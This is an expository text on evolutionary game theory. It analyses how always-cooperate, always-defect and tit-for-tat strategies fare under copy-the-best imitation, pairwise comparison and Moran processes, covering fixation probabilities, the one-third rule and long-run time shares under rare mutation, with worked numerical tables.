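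The population now becomes uniform only by chance. The players behave like N coins, with one picked at random and tossed again at each step until all show the same side. Only 2 of the 2^N possible arrangements are uniform. If a single player differs from the rest at the start, the average wait is exactly 2^N − 2 steps. From an even split it is slightly longer, at 16 steps for 4 players and about 1,170 for 10.

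Physicists know this process as the Ehrenfest model, in which balls move at random between urns. Song and Yao (2016), in *A new method for computing the expected waiting time*, prove a formula for how long N balls take to move from one urn to another. With two urns, the average is N/2 times the sum of 2^k/k for k from 1 to N, which is 1,187 moves for 10 balls. Every step in their model moves a ball, whereas half the revisions in the population change nothing, which doubles the wait. But the population can stop at either ALLC or TFT, whereas their formula is for filling one particular urn, which halves the wait. These two differences nearly cancel, and both waits grow like 2^N.

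The other parts of the process are quick. With 15 players, five of each strategy, an unbroken takeover by ALLD takes 44 steps on average, while a mixture of ALLC and TFT in the same population takes more than 32,000 steps to become uniform. With 60 players, the largest population in which Kehagias ran this game, the mixture takes about 1.2 × 10^18 steps. If each of the 60 players revised once a second, that would be some 600 million years. Although the population will eventually become uniform with probability one, an observer during that time would see about 30 ALLC and 30 TFT players, give or take four or so.

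Mixtures can last this long in other games too, for a different reason. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) studies one-round games in which players copy a randomly chosen other player with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. When everyone plays everyone, the prisoner's dilemma settles quickly. The Snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector, quickly reaches a mixture of cooperators and defectors and stays there for a time exponential in the population size. The payoffs maintain this mixture because whichever strategy becomes rare earns more. ALLC and TFT earn the same in every mixture of the two, so only the way players break ties keeps both around.

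A small change to the tie-break removes the effect. Suppose the reviser copies a randomly chosen top-earning player, instead of choosing between the top strategies with equal chance. A common strategy then has more users to copy, which exactly offsets its having more users who might leave. The result is ordinary neutral drift, and the average number of steps from half and half to a uniform population becomes far smaller:

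| Population | Choosing a top strategy at random | Choosing a top player at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,170 | 65 |
| 20 | 1.1 million | 270 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2,500 |

Kehagias's verbal description of the rule could fit either column, but the formula gives each top strategy the same chance, which is the slow version. The choice between the two versions determines whether ALLC and TFT coexist for a few thousand steps or practically forever, though few modellers would think of it as an assumption about cooperation.

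Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, break ties by always favouring the same strategy. With this rule, a ten-player population of half ALLC and half TFT would become uniform in about 23 steps. Their paper is about populations with two strategies and several types of player, where each type gets different payoffs from the same strategy. Such a population may have no end state. A small one can fluctuate forever, because each change in the numbers makes a different group the highest earner.

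In simulations of one example with six types, at population sizes of 40, 80, 160 and 320, the gap between the highest and lowest share of one strategy late in each run narrowed as the population grew. This gap provably vanishes in the limit. The mixture of always cooperate and tit-for-tat also fluctuates less in larger populations. Its shares typically stray from one half by 13 percentage points in a population of 15 and by 1.6 points in a population of 1,000. A large population therefore looks settled even though individual players keep switching strategies.

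### Rules that compare totals

Kehagias tried four other update rules with 15 players. Under pairwise comparison, a player switches to a better strategy with a probability proportional to how much higher its payoff is. Pairwise proportional comparison multiplies that probability by the strategy's share of the population. The third rule compares each strategy's payoff with the population average. The fourth, logit, gives every strategy a chance of being chosen that rises exponentially with its payoff, and a noise parameter sets how steeply. The resulting diagrams of moves between states differ considerably from those for copy-the-best, most of all under logit.

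In all four rules, a strategy's payoff is the total earned by all of its users, so a strategy can lead simply because many players use it. Suppose 14 players use ALLC and one uses ALLD. The defector earns 56,000 and each ALLC player 40,000, so under copy-the-best everyone switches to ALLD. But the 14 ALLC players together earn 560,000, so under pairwise comparison the defector switches to ALLC, despite having the highest individual income. With these payoffs and no TFT players, ALLC drives out ALLD whenever at least 10 of the 15 players start with ALLC, although each defector earns more than each cooperator throughout.

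Comparing strategies by their total payoffs can also work against TFT. With three ALLC, seven ALLD and five TFT players, each TFT player earns 34,993 and each ALLD player 34,010, so copying the best performer is certain to lead to cooperation. But the seven defectors together earn 238,070 and the five TFT players 174,965, so under pairwise comparison any TFT player who revises becomes a defector. When there are no defectors, the more common of ALLC and TFT always has the larger total, so it takes over the population within a few dozen steps instead of its share hovering around one half.

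Such rules usually compare what a single user of each strategy earns, rather than the strategies' totals. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010), which Kehagias names as the main starting point for the model, defines them this way. One of them is the pairwise copying from the previous section that leads to the replicator equation. Kehagias's pairwise proportional comparison has nearly the same form but uses totals in place of payoffs per user, so we can learn little from its results about how players who imitate successful individuals would behave.

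Kehagias also reports that these diagrams contain many more absorbing states than those for copy-the-best. The printed rules do not explain the additional states. Under either pairwise rule, or the comparison with the average, a player whose strategy has a smaller total than another always has some chance of leaving it. A mixture can therefore be absorbing only if all its strategies have equal totals, which never happens with 15 players and these payoffs. Under logit, even an unused strategy has a tiny chance of adoption, because the exponential of a zero total is 1, so strictly speaking no state is absorbing. The additional absorbing states may come from how the program handles very large numbers or divisions by zero.

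### Copying the best is not best response

Kehagias calls copy-the-best "Best Response", a term that normally means a different rule. *An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018), a guide to software for simulating such populations, lists "imitate the best" and "best response" separately. A player who imitates the best looks at what others earn and can adopt only a strategy already in use, whereas a best response is whichever strategy would earn the most against the current population, even if nobody uses it.

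In this game, copying the best performer and choosing the best response can lead to different end states. If all 15 players use ALLC, there is no defector to copy, so the population never changes under copy-the-best. A player who chooses the best response would switch to ALLD, which would earn 56,000 instead of 42,000.

A population of TFT players holds out longer. Against 14 TFT players, ALLC and TFT both earn 42,000 and ALLD only 28,028, so both cooperative strategies are best responses, and players who choose between them at random begin to adopt ALLC. Once seven of a player's 14 opponents use ALLC, ALLD earns 42,014 and becomes the best response. TFT may drive back the defectors several times, as it does under copy-the-best, but each time the population again becomes a mix of ALLC and TFT and the defectors return. Universal defection is the only state that players never leave, because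 against 14 defectors ALLD earns 28,000 and TFT 27,986. With 15 players and random tie-breaking, best response therefore eventually leads every starting mix to ALLD, including the mixes from which copying the best performer always leads to cooperation.

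## How likely is one tit-for-tat player to take over a population of defectors?

A lone TFT player among defectors dies out under both the replicator equation and copy-the-best, because under neither rule can a strategy with a slightly lower payoff spread by chance. In a finite population with random copying, it can. If one other player happens to copy TFT, that matters a great deal, because two TFT players can cooperate with each other.

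### One birth and one death at a time

The Moran process began as a model of genes in a population of fixed size. Each step goes as follows:

1. Everyone plays everyone else, which sets each player's fitness (1 − w plus w times its average payoff per match).
2. One player reproduces. Each player's chance of being that one is proportional to its fitness.
3. The offspring uses its parent's strategy and takes the place of a player picked at random, with the same chance for everyone.

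The process also describes imitation, with one random player dropping its strategy for that of a player who is probably doing well.

If a population in the running example has one TFT player and three ALLD players, and w = 1, the TFT player earns 9.1 from each defector, or 27.3 in all. Each ALLD player earns 14 from the TFT player and 10 from each of the other two defectors, or 34 in all. The TFT player reproduces with probability 27.3/129.3, or 21%, and its offspring replaces a defector with probability 75%, so the number of TFT players rises to two with probability 15.8%. It falls to zero with probability 19.7%, and otherwise stays at one. A fall is 1.245 times as likely as a rise, which is the ratio of the payoffs, 34/27.3.

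This holds for any number i of TFT players. The numbers of TFT and ALLD players affect rises and falls equally and cancel out, leaving the ratio

r(i) = fitness of ALLD / fitness of TFT, when i players use TFT.

### The formula

The fixation probability ρ is the chance that TFT spreads from one player to the whole population. Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies*, derive it from how much each additional TFT player raises the chance of takeover. Let π(i) be the chance that TFT takes over when i players use it, so that π(0) = 0 and π(N) = 1. The i-th player raises this chance by π(i) − π(i−1).

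Before a step, the chance of takeover must equal the average of the chances after it. The possible gain from a rise, weighted by its probability, therefore balances the possible loss from a fall. Since a fall is r(i) times as likely as a rise, the (i+1)-th TFT player adds r(i) times as much as the i-th did. The first adds ρ, the second ρ × r(1), the third ρ × r(1) × r(2), and so on. All N contributions sum to 1, which gives

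1/ρ = 1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)⋯r(N−1)

In the population of four, the ratios are 1.245, 0.788 and 0.608. The sum is 1 + 1.245 + 0.982 + 0.597 = 3.82, so TFT takes over with probability 26.1%.

If w is zero, payoffs do not affect fitness, so every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Selection is said to favour TFT replacing ALLD if ρ exceeds this neutral value. In a population of four the neutral value is 25%, so TFT is slightly more likely to take over than a strategy with no effect on fitness, even though a lone TFT player earns less than the defectors around it.

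### The one-third rule

Nowak and colleagues found that in a large population under weak selection, TFT's chance of taking over exceeds the neutral value when the threshold x*, the share of TFT players above which TFT earns more than ALLD, is below one third.

The formula shows where the third comes from. Let h(i) be TFT's payoff lead over ALLD when i players use TFT. For very small w, each ratio r(i) is about 1 − w × h(i), and a product of several ratios is about 1 minus w times the sum of their leads. The lead h(1) enters all N−1 products, h(2) enters N−2 of them, and h(N−1) only the last. So

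1/ρ ≈ N − w × [(N−1)h(1) + (N−2)h(2) + … + h(N−1)]

One TFT player's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if the sum in brackets is positive. The sum gives most weight to the early stages, when TFT is rare. In a large population, a state with TFT share x has weight 1 − x, and the weighted average of x is one third. TFT's lead is linear in x, so its weighted average equals the lead at x = 1/3, which is positive exactly when x* is below one third.

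In the running example, x* is 5.3% and TFT's lead at a one-third share is 4.73. In *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, Sample and Allen (2016) prove a formula for ρ that amounts to 1/N + (w/2) × this lead. With N = 100 and w = 0.001, the probability ρ that one TFT player takes over is about 0.012, compared with 0.010 for a neutral newcomer.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold x* is 1/(2m − 3), so TFT needs more than three rounds in a large population. With S = 0.1 instead of 0, three rounds are just enough, because x* is then 31%. Matches must be longer in small populations, where each opponent that TFT helps by cooperating is also a large part of the competition. Nowak and colleagues calculate that TFT needs more than 6.75 rounds with four players and more than 10.5 with three. With two players no match is long enough, because the TFT player always scores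 less than its only rival.

### Why large populations keep TFT out

The one-third rule applies to weak selection, and Sample and Allen show that it holds if w goes to zero first and N then grows. If N grows first, with w fixed at any positive value, ρ goes to zero whenever the newcomer scores no more against residents than they score against each other. TFT scores 9.1 against ALLD and ALLD scores 10 against itself, so ρ goes to zero for TFT however small x* is. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* derives its weak-selection formula for N times w much less than 1. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when the population size itself fluctuates.

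The cause is the string of ratios above 1 at the start of the formula. Each is only slightly unfavourable to TFT, but larger populations have more of them, so their product is larger. With 100 players and w = 1, ALLD is ahead until seven players use TFT. The first six ratios run from 1.10 down to 1.01, and their product is 1.37. With 1,000 players there are 54 such ratios and the product is about 12. With 10,000 players there are 533 and the product is about 50 billion.

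Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, replace the sum by an integral to find how ρ behaves for large N when both strategies are best replies to themselves. Applied to the running example with w = 1, their method gives

1/ρ ≈ 1.95 × √N × e^(0.00245N)

The exponent is N times the integral of ln[(10 + 4x)/(9.1 + 20.9x)] from x = 0 to x*, where the numerator and denominator are the payoffs of ALLD and TFT. Souza and colleagues point out that replacing the sum with an integral leaves an error that does not vanish as N grows. Here it raises the factor from 1.95 to about 2.08.

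The figures in the table were calculated by summing the full formula for the running example and are not results published in any of these papers.

| Players (N) | Chance that one TFT player takes over (ρ) | Relative to the neutral 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.05 times |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 0.046 (1 in 22) | 4.6 times |
| 200 | 0.024 (1 in 42) | 4.7 times |
| 1,000 | 0.0013 (1 in 757) | 1.3 times |
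| 10,000 | 1 in 9.5 trillion | about a billionth |

One TFT player's chance of taking over exceeds the neutral value from N = 4 to about N = 1,140. The advantage is greatest between 100 and 200 players, and Antal and Scheuring likewise mention a chance four or five times the neutral one. The range depends on w: with w = 0.01, the exponent is about eleven times smaller, and the chance stays above the neutral value up to roughly 13,000 players.

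*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with a narrower range of population sizes. The first strategy earns 2.9 against itself and 1.8 against the second. The second earns 2.2 against the first and 2 against itself. Selection favours the first strategy replacing the second only if the population has between 10 and 76 players. The first strategy's threshold is 2/9, which is below one third, so under the weak-selection rule selection would favour the replacement in every sufficiently large population.

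Nowak and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations. A resident strategy must earn more than a single mutant, which is close to the usual test, and the mutant's chance of taking over must be below 1/N. In the running example, ALLD meets the first condition at every population size, but it meets the second only in populations of two or three players or of more than about 1,140.

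At N = 100, a single TFT player among defectors beats the neutral value but still fails to take over 21 times out of 22. Its chance of success would rise only to 9.8% even if matches went on forever. Nowak and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the chance of taking over for any newcomer that scores lower against the residents than they score against each other. At w = 1 in a large population, the limit for a newcomer scoring 9.1 against ALLD is 9.1/(9.1 + 10), or 48%. This is the chance that the newcomer reproduces before it disappears, so even a strategy that was certain to take over once it had two players would fail about half the time.

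Starting with a few more TFT players makes a large difference. Among 100 players, five TFT players take over with probability 27%, nine with probability 52% and twenty with probability 93%. As the population grows, the change from almost certain failure to almost certain success happens over a narrower range of starting shares. In a population of 10,000, TFT takes over about 4% of the time from a starting share of 4%, and about 98% of the time from a share of 7%. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) treats this sensitivity to small differences in the starting point as a general feature of the Moran process. In the limit of an infinite population, the range narrows to the sharp threshold of the replicator equation.

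### All six takeovers

The same formula gives the chance of a single newcomer for every pair of strategies. For 100 players and w = 1, the running example gives:

| Newcomer | into ALLC | into ALLD | into TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | – | 2 × 10^−36 | 0.01 |
| ALLD | 0.41 | – | 10^−20 |
| TFT | 0.01 | 0.046 | – |

A lone defector among ALLC players earns 50 per match against their 30 or so, but its strategy still fails to take over more often than it succeeds. Antal and Scheuring show that when one strategy always earns more than the other, the chance that a single player using it takes over a large population approaches 1 minus the ratio of the residents' payoff to the newcomer's, which here is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. The defector can die before it reproduces, and its first few descendants can die too. This chance hardly depends on N, so ALLD can still readily take over from ALLC in populations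 where TFT has no realistic chance against ALLD.

Only neutral drift acts between ALLC and TFT, so a single player of either strategy takes over a population of the other with probability exactly 1/N, whatever w is. Defectors almost never replace TFT unless ALLC has spread first.

TFT rarely takes over a large population of defectors, but when it does, the takeover is quick. Antal and Scheuring prove that, for any two strategies, a successful takeover takes the same number of steps on average whichever one replaces the other. Between neutral strategies such as ALLC and TFT, it takes N(N−1) steps, or 9,900 for 100 players. For a defector spreading through ALLC, their large-N approximation gives roughly 1,200 steps. The time for TFT to replace ALLD also grows only like N ln N.

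### When some of the residents are ALLC

With three strategies present, there is no formula like the one above. Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, prove that the probabilities are the unique solution of a system of linear equations, one for each mixture, and bound them by comparison with two-strategy processes. For three players, one of each type, the calculation is short. In the running example with w = 1, ALLD earns 64, TFT 39.1 and ALLC 31. After the first change in the mixture, only two strategies remain, and the two-strategy formula gives each one's chance of taking over from there. Overall, ALLD takes over the population 53% of the time, TFT 31% and ALLC 16%. Under copy-the-best, ALLD always takes over from this starting mixture.

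In *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* (2007), Wang, Fu and colleagues study how a single TFT player fares when the other players are a mixture of ALLC and ALLD. In each round, a player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, r for mutual defection, 1 + r for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. They solve the equations numerically for 50 players and w = 0.1 to find the highest r at which TFT's chance of taking over is still above 1/N. With m rounds, this limit is about (m−1)/(m+2) if the chance has to be above 1/N for at least one mixture of residents, and about (m−1)/(m+2.6) if it has to be above 1/N for every mixture. For ten rounds, the limits are 0.75 and 0.71.

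The first limit is the one-third rule for TFT against ALLD, rewritten in terms of r. Wang and colleagues present the gap between the two limits as a result for weak selection, but it disappears when selection is really weak. In their game TFT's expected gain per step, while w is small, is proportional to

t × d × [(m − 1 − mr)t − r(1 − t)]

where t and d are the shares of TFT and ALLD. ALLC's share has dropped out, because what TFT loses to defectors who exploit ALLC almost balances what it gains on ALLC itself. The expected split of the other players between ALLC and ALLD also stays where it started while payoffs barely matter. TFT's total advantage is therefore proportional to the share of defectors among the original residents. Adding ALLC players makes the advantage smaller but cannot reverse it, so both limits on r must coincide. With w = 0.1 and ten-round matches, cooperators have a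 fitness of up to 1.9 against a baseline of 0.9, which is not weak selection.

The distinction does matter for other payoffs. The cancellation works because T − R equals P − S in their game. In the running example these are 2 and 0.9, and the same calculation for a large population gives TFT an advantage of

(w/6) × p × (3.2 + 11p)

over 1/N, where p is the starting share of defectors among the residents. If half the residents are ALLC, TFT keeps only 31% of the advantage it has against defectors alone. With six rounds instead of ten, TFT would still be favoured against a population of defectors, but not if nearly all residents were ALLC, since defectors would gain too much from exploiting them.

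Wang and colleagues draw two further conclusions that do not follow. They treat a second threshold, x** = mr/(m−1), as additional evidence that long matches help TFT. This threshold is the share of TFT at which a rare defector earns the same payoff as everyone else in a population of only ALLC and TFT. Their condition on x** is the condition on r multiplied by m/(m−1), so it adds no information about whether TFT can take over.

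They also conclude that under weak selection a single TFT player can invade "with high probability almost one". Their calculations show only that its chance exceeds 1/N, which is 2% for 50 players. When selection is weak, a lone player is about as likely to disappear before reproducing as it is to reproduce, so its chance of taking over cannot be much above one half. The actual chance stays close to 1/N.

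## If rare mutants keep arriving, where does the population spend its time?

A takeover is permanent only if lost strategies never return. If offspring in the Moran process mutate at any rate u above zero, lost strategies keep reappearing, so no state is absorbing. The population can get from any mixture to any other, and in the long run the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value that does not depend on where it started. Some strategies last much longer than others before being replaced.

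### From thousands of states to three

A population of 100 can be in 5,151 different mixtures of the three strategies, and a population of 1,000 in 501,501. Calculating exactly what share of its time the population spends in each mixture over the long run means solving one equation per mixture. Fudenberg and Imhof proved in *Imitation processes with small mutations* (2006) that three equations are enough when mutations are very rare.

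Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, explain why a population with rare mutations is nearly always uniform. A uniform population waits a very long time for a mutant, whose strategy usually dies out or takes over long before the next mutant arrives. The population's history is therefore a series of jumps between uniform states. If mutation becomes ten times rarer, the time spent in mixtures of two strategies also falls about tenfold, and the time in mixtures of all three falls even more.

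The proof requires that a strategy nobody uses can return only by mutation, and that without mutation every mixture eventually becomes uniform. The population almost never contains all three strategies at once, so the proof needs no further assumption about how they behave together. It uses only the two-strategy takeover chances from the previous section, which avoids the hardest part of the problem.

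Let a, d and t stand for ALLC, ALLD and TFT, and write ρ(d→t) for the chance that one TFT player takes over a population of ALLD players. Let ε be the chance per step that a mutant using one particular other strategy appears, which is u/3 if mutants pick among all three strategies at random. The chances of jumping from the row's state to the column's state are then:

| | to all ALLC | to all ALLD | to all TFT |
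|---|---|---|---|
| all ALLC | 1 − ε[ρ(a→d) + ρ(a→t)] | ε ρ(a→d) | ε ρ(a→t) |
| all ALLD | ε ρ(d→a) | 1 − ε[ρ(d→a) + ρ(d→t)] | ε ρ(d→t) |
| all TFT | ε ρ(t→a) | ε ρ(t→d) | 1 − ε[ρ(t→a) + ρ(t→d)] |

In the long run the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For ALLD this means

(time in ALLD) × [ρ(d→a) + ρ(d→t)] = (time in ALLC) × ρ(a→d) + (time in TFT) × ρ(t→d)

The other two states have equations of the same form. ε multiplies both sides and cancels, so the time shares do not depend on how rare the mutations are, as long as they are rare enough. The solution is that the three shares are proportional to these weights:

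- ALLC: ρ(d→a)ρ(t→a) + ρ(d→a)ρ(t→d) + ρ(t→a)ρ(d→t)
- ALLD: ρ(t→a)ρ(a→d) + ρ(a→d)ρ(t→d) + ρ(t→d)ρ(a→t)
- TFT: ρ(d→a)ρ(a→t) + ρ(a→d)ρ(d→t) + ρ(a→t)ρ(d→t)

Each product for a state represents one way for both of the other states to lead to that state. For example, the middle product for TFT represents the route from ALLC to ALLD and then to TFT.

### The cycle from defection to cooperation and back

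Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied these three strategies in a finite population with mutation. Their model is the Moran process described in the previous section, with matches of m rounds and a complexity cost c subtracted from TFT's payoff once per match. Bladon and colleagues took the payoffs in the running example from this paper.

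In this game only ALLD is a strict best reply to itself, which makes it the only strict equilibrium. The theory of infinitely large populations would therefore lead one to expect defection. In finite populations, however, Imhof and colleagues observed noisy oscillations from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, and found that the time average of these oscillations can lie entirely on TFT.

The cycle runs from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD because of the previous section's takeover chances. In a population of 100 players, a single mutant's chance of taking over is 0.046 for TFT in ALLD, 0.01 for ALLC in TFT and 0.41 for ALLD in ALLC. In the reverse direction, ALLD practically never replaces TFT, and ALLC practically never replaces ALLD. TFT replaces ALLC as often as ALLC replaces TFT, but an ALLD mutant is about 40 times more likely than a TFT mutant to take over a population of ALLC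 players.

### Time shares in the running example

If we leave out the two practically impossible jumps and write ρ for ρ(d→t) as before, the weights simplify to

ALLC : ALLD : TFT = ρ/ρ(a→d) : 1 : Nρ + ρ/ρ(a→d)

The term ρ/ρ(a→d) is small in all but the smallest populations, so the ratio of time in TFT to time in ALLD is roughly N to 1/ρ. Both numbers are average waiting times, counted in mutants. In a population of 100 defectors, an average of 22 TFT mutants (1/ρ) appear before one takes over. In a TFT population of the same size, an average of 100 ALLC mutants (N) appear before one takes over by drift. An ALLC population is taken over by the second or third ALLD mutant, on average.

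The figures in the next table come from putting the takeover chances for the running example, with w = 1 and c = 0, into the weights above. They do not appear in any of the papers.

| Players (N) | Time in ALLC | Time in ALLD | Time in TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 100 | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| 200 | 1% | 17% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 43% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 0.02% | 86% | 14% |
| 5,000 | almost none | 99.98% | 0.02% |

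Both TFT and ALLD last longer in larger populations. An ALLC mutant takes over a TFT population by drift with probability 1/N, so TFT's stay grows in proportion to N. A TFT mutant takes over an ALLD population with probability ρ. ALLD's stay grows faster in the end, because 1/ρ eventually rises exponentially with N. The two stays are equal at about 1,140 players, the size at which ρ falls below 1/N.

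ALLC is almost never present in the larger populations, yet it determines the outcome there. In a population with only ALLD and TFT, the ratio of TFT's time share to ALLD's is ρ(d→t)/ρ(t→d). *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) analyses this case in full and shows that in a large population, the strategy with the higher log payoff, averaged over all mixtures of the two, gets practically all the time. In the running example these averages are 2.92 for TFT and 2.48 for ALLD, so TFT's odds grow roughly like e^(0.44N). With 10,000 players, a TFT mutant takes over an ALLD population only once in 9.5 trillion attempts, but an ALLD mutant takes over a TFT population so much more rarely that TFT still gets nearly all the time. Once ALLC is available, ALLD no longer has to replace TFT directly, because the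 population can drift from TFT to ALLC, which ALLD can then replace.

The shares also depend on how often each kind of mutant arrives. Fudenberg and Imhof's 2006 paper gives an example with three other strategies and ten players, where the population spends 6% of its time at one of the strategies. If players of that strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others, its share rises to 87%. With 50 players, the same change raises its share only to 0.4%, because the payoff differences outweigh it. In the running example, a larger population does not offset unequal mutation rates. If defectors turn into TFT players ten times less often than other mutations occur, TFT's share at N = 100 drops from 81% to 32%, and ALLD's hold only gets stronger as N grows.

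### How the time average can be all TFT

With ten rounds per match, the population spends at most about 82% of its time at TFT, and almost none if it is very large. The 2005 result requires longer matches. With 100 rounds and the rest of the running example unchanged, TFT's share is about 96% at N = 1,000 and 98% at N = 10,000, and ALLD does not catch up until N reaches roughly 275,000. In matches that never end, TFT has no threshold to get past, and its share rises from 89% at N = 100 to 97% at N = 1,000 and 99% at N = 10,000, approaching 100% as N grows further.

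Imhof and colleagues stated their finding without proof. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) supplied the tools to prove it. The paper covers a class of update rules in which one player at a time copies another and the strategy with the higher payoff is more likely to spread. It also includes a fourth strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. TFT's cost is zero throughout.

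For a fixed number of rounds, if mutation first goes to zero and the population size N then grows without limit, the share of time the population spends in ALLD approaches 1. The chance of each jump out of ALLD shrinks exponentially with N. From any other state, the population can reach ALLD by steps at least as likely as drift, whose chance shrinks only like 1/N. When N is large, escapes from ALLD are therefore much rarer than returns to it.

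If matches are endless, the result is different. A TFT player still has only a small chance of taking over a large population of defectors, but N times that chance now grows without limit, so the population leaves ALLD sooner than drift takes it out of TFT. When 2R is greater than T + P, TFT gets two thirds of the time and win-stay, lose-shift one third. Otherwise TFT gets everything. With the running example's payoffs 2R and T + P are both exactly 6, so TFT gets everything even with the fourth strategy present. (Adding strategies can easily change such results, and *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* makes an unbiased set its first principle.)

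Real matches end, so the useful result lies between these two. For any target share below 100%, there is a minimum population size N₀ such that, for any larger size N₁, sufficiently long matches give TFT at least that share in every population between N₀ and N₁. If 2R is greater than T + P, the shares instead come just as close to two thirds and one third. The match length has to be chosen after the population range, because no single length works for all population sizes. Any finite match leaves TFT a threshold to cross, and that threshold becomes insurmountable when N is large enough.

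The next table shows the outcome for the three strategies alone, with the limits taken in the order given.

| Limits, in order | Complexity cost | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| mutation to 0, then N to infinity, with m fixed | none | all ALLD |
| mutation to 0, then m to infinity, then N to infinity | none | all TFT |
| mutation to 0, then m to infinity, then N to infinity | fixed amount per round | all ALLD |
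| mutation to 0, then selection strength w to 0, with N and m fixed | any | one third each |

The first three rows hold for any fixed selection strength above zero. In the last row, selection strength goes to zero first, so payoffs have no effect and every mutant's chance of taking over is 1/N.

For the population to leave ALLD, the update rule also has to let a lower-scoring strategy spread by chance. Copy-the-best, the rule Kehagias used, satisfies the conditions of the 2006 theorem, but under it a single TFT or ALLC player among defectors always dies out. The population can still drift from TFT to ALLC and then fall to ALLD, so ALLD is the only strategy that a single mutant cannot displace. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the share of time spent at ALLD therefore approaches one, for every population size above two and any match length. Leaving ALLD would take two TFT mutants at nearly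 the same time, and such coincidences become negligible when mutations are rare.

### What a small cost does

In a population of TFT players without defectors, TFT earns 30 − c per match and an ALLC mutant earns 30. ALLC no longer has to rely on drift alone. With w = 1, the two-strategy formula gives its chance of taking over as

ρ(t→a) = (c/30) / [1 − (1 − c/30)^N]

For c close to zero this is 1/N. For any fixed c above zero it falls as the population grows and levels off at c/30. The population's stays at TFT therefore stop lengthening with N, while its stays at ALLD keep growing exponentially. The cost also lowers TFT's chance of taking over a population of defectors. At N = 100, that chance falls from 4.6% to 4.2% with a cost of 0.1 and to 1.5% with a cost of 1.

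| Cost per match (c) | ALLC's chance of replacing TFT, N = 100 | Time in TFT, N = 100 | Time in TFT, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% | 17% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% | under 0.001% |

These figures also come from applying the formulas to the running example. A cost of 0.1 is a third of one percent of what a TFT player earns from a cooperative match, but with 1,000 players it cuts the time the population spends at TFT by more than two thirds. The cost has little effect only if it is much smaller than mR/N, which is 0.3 for 100 players and 0.03 for 1,000. The 2005 result therefore holds for a population of moderate size in which remembering the other player's last move has almost no cost.

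Mistakes have much the same effect, because they make ALLC earn more than TFT in a population of TFT players. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) studies endless matches with occasional wrong moves, taking the limit of rare mutations first and then of large populations. The population spends all its time at TFT when ALLD is the only other strategy, but all its time at ALLD when ALLC is added. The proof uses the same two facts as before. As the population grows, ALLC's chance of replacing TFT stays above a fixed positive value, while TFT's chance of replacing ALLD shrinks exponentially. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, which also includes errors, a single TFT player takes over a population of 100 that otherwise consists of defectors with probability 0.013, only just above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant.

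### How rare is rare enough?

The method assumes that each mutant's strategy either disappears or takes over before the next mutant arrives. This happens quickly when one strategy clearly earns more than the other, but drift between ALLC and TFT is slow. A neutral mutant's strategy takes N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N−1)) steps on average to disappear or take over, which is about 520 steps for 100 players and 7,500 for 1,000. Most of these mutants disappear early, but the few that take over, which the cycle depends on, need N(N−1) steps on average.

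If an ALLD mutant arrives during one of these long drifts, it meets a mixture of ALLC and TFT, so the pairwise chances no longer apply. Once ALLC has drifted above 44% of the players, the defector can set off one of the bursts of defection described earlier, which either strengthens TFT or ends with ALLD taking over. These interruptions can therefore lengthen or shorten TFT's stay.

The expected number of ALLD mutants during a successful drift is (u/3) × N(N−1). To keep this at 0.1 or less, u must be below about 0.00003 for 100 players and below 0.0000003 for 1,000. At these rates, one full cycle from ALLD through TFT and ALLC back to ALLD takes about 12 million steps with 100 players and 18 billion with 1,000. N steps replace each player once on average, so these times are about 120,000 and 18 million generations.

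Requejo, Camacho and colleagues (2012), in *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents*, checked the method against simulations of a different game. Its three strategies, which also replace one another in a cycle, are cooperators, defectors and "jokers", who damage a common pot without sharing in it. The population spent negligible time in mixtures only when the mutation rate was below roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001, depending on the update rule. At higher rates, up to about 0.001 to 0.01, it spent as much time in mixtures as in uniform states, although the cycles remained clearly visible. As long as the jokers do damage, no two of these strategies earn the same, so their takeovers do not depend on neutral drift. At the same population size, the contest between ALLC, ALLD and TFT is likely to need rarer mutations for the time in mixtures to be negligible.

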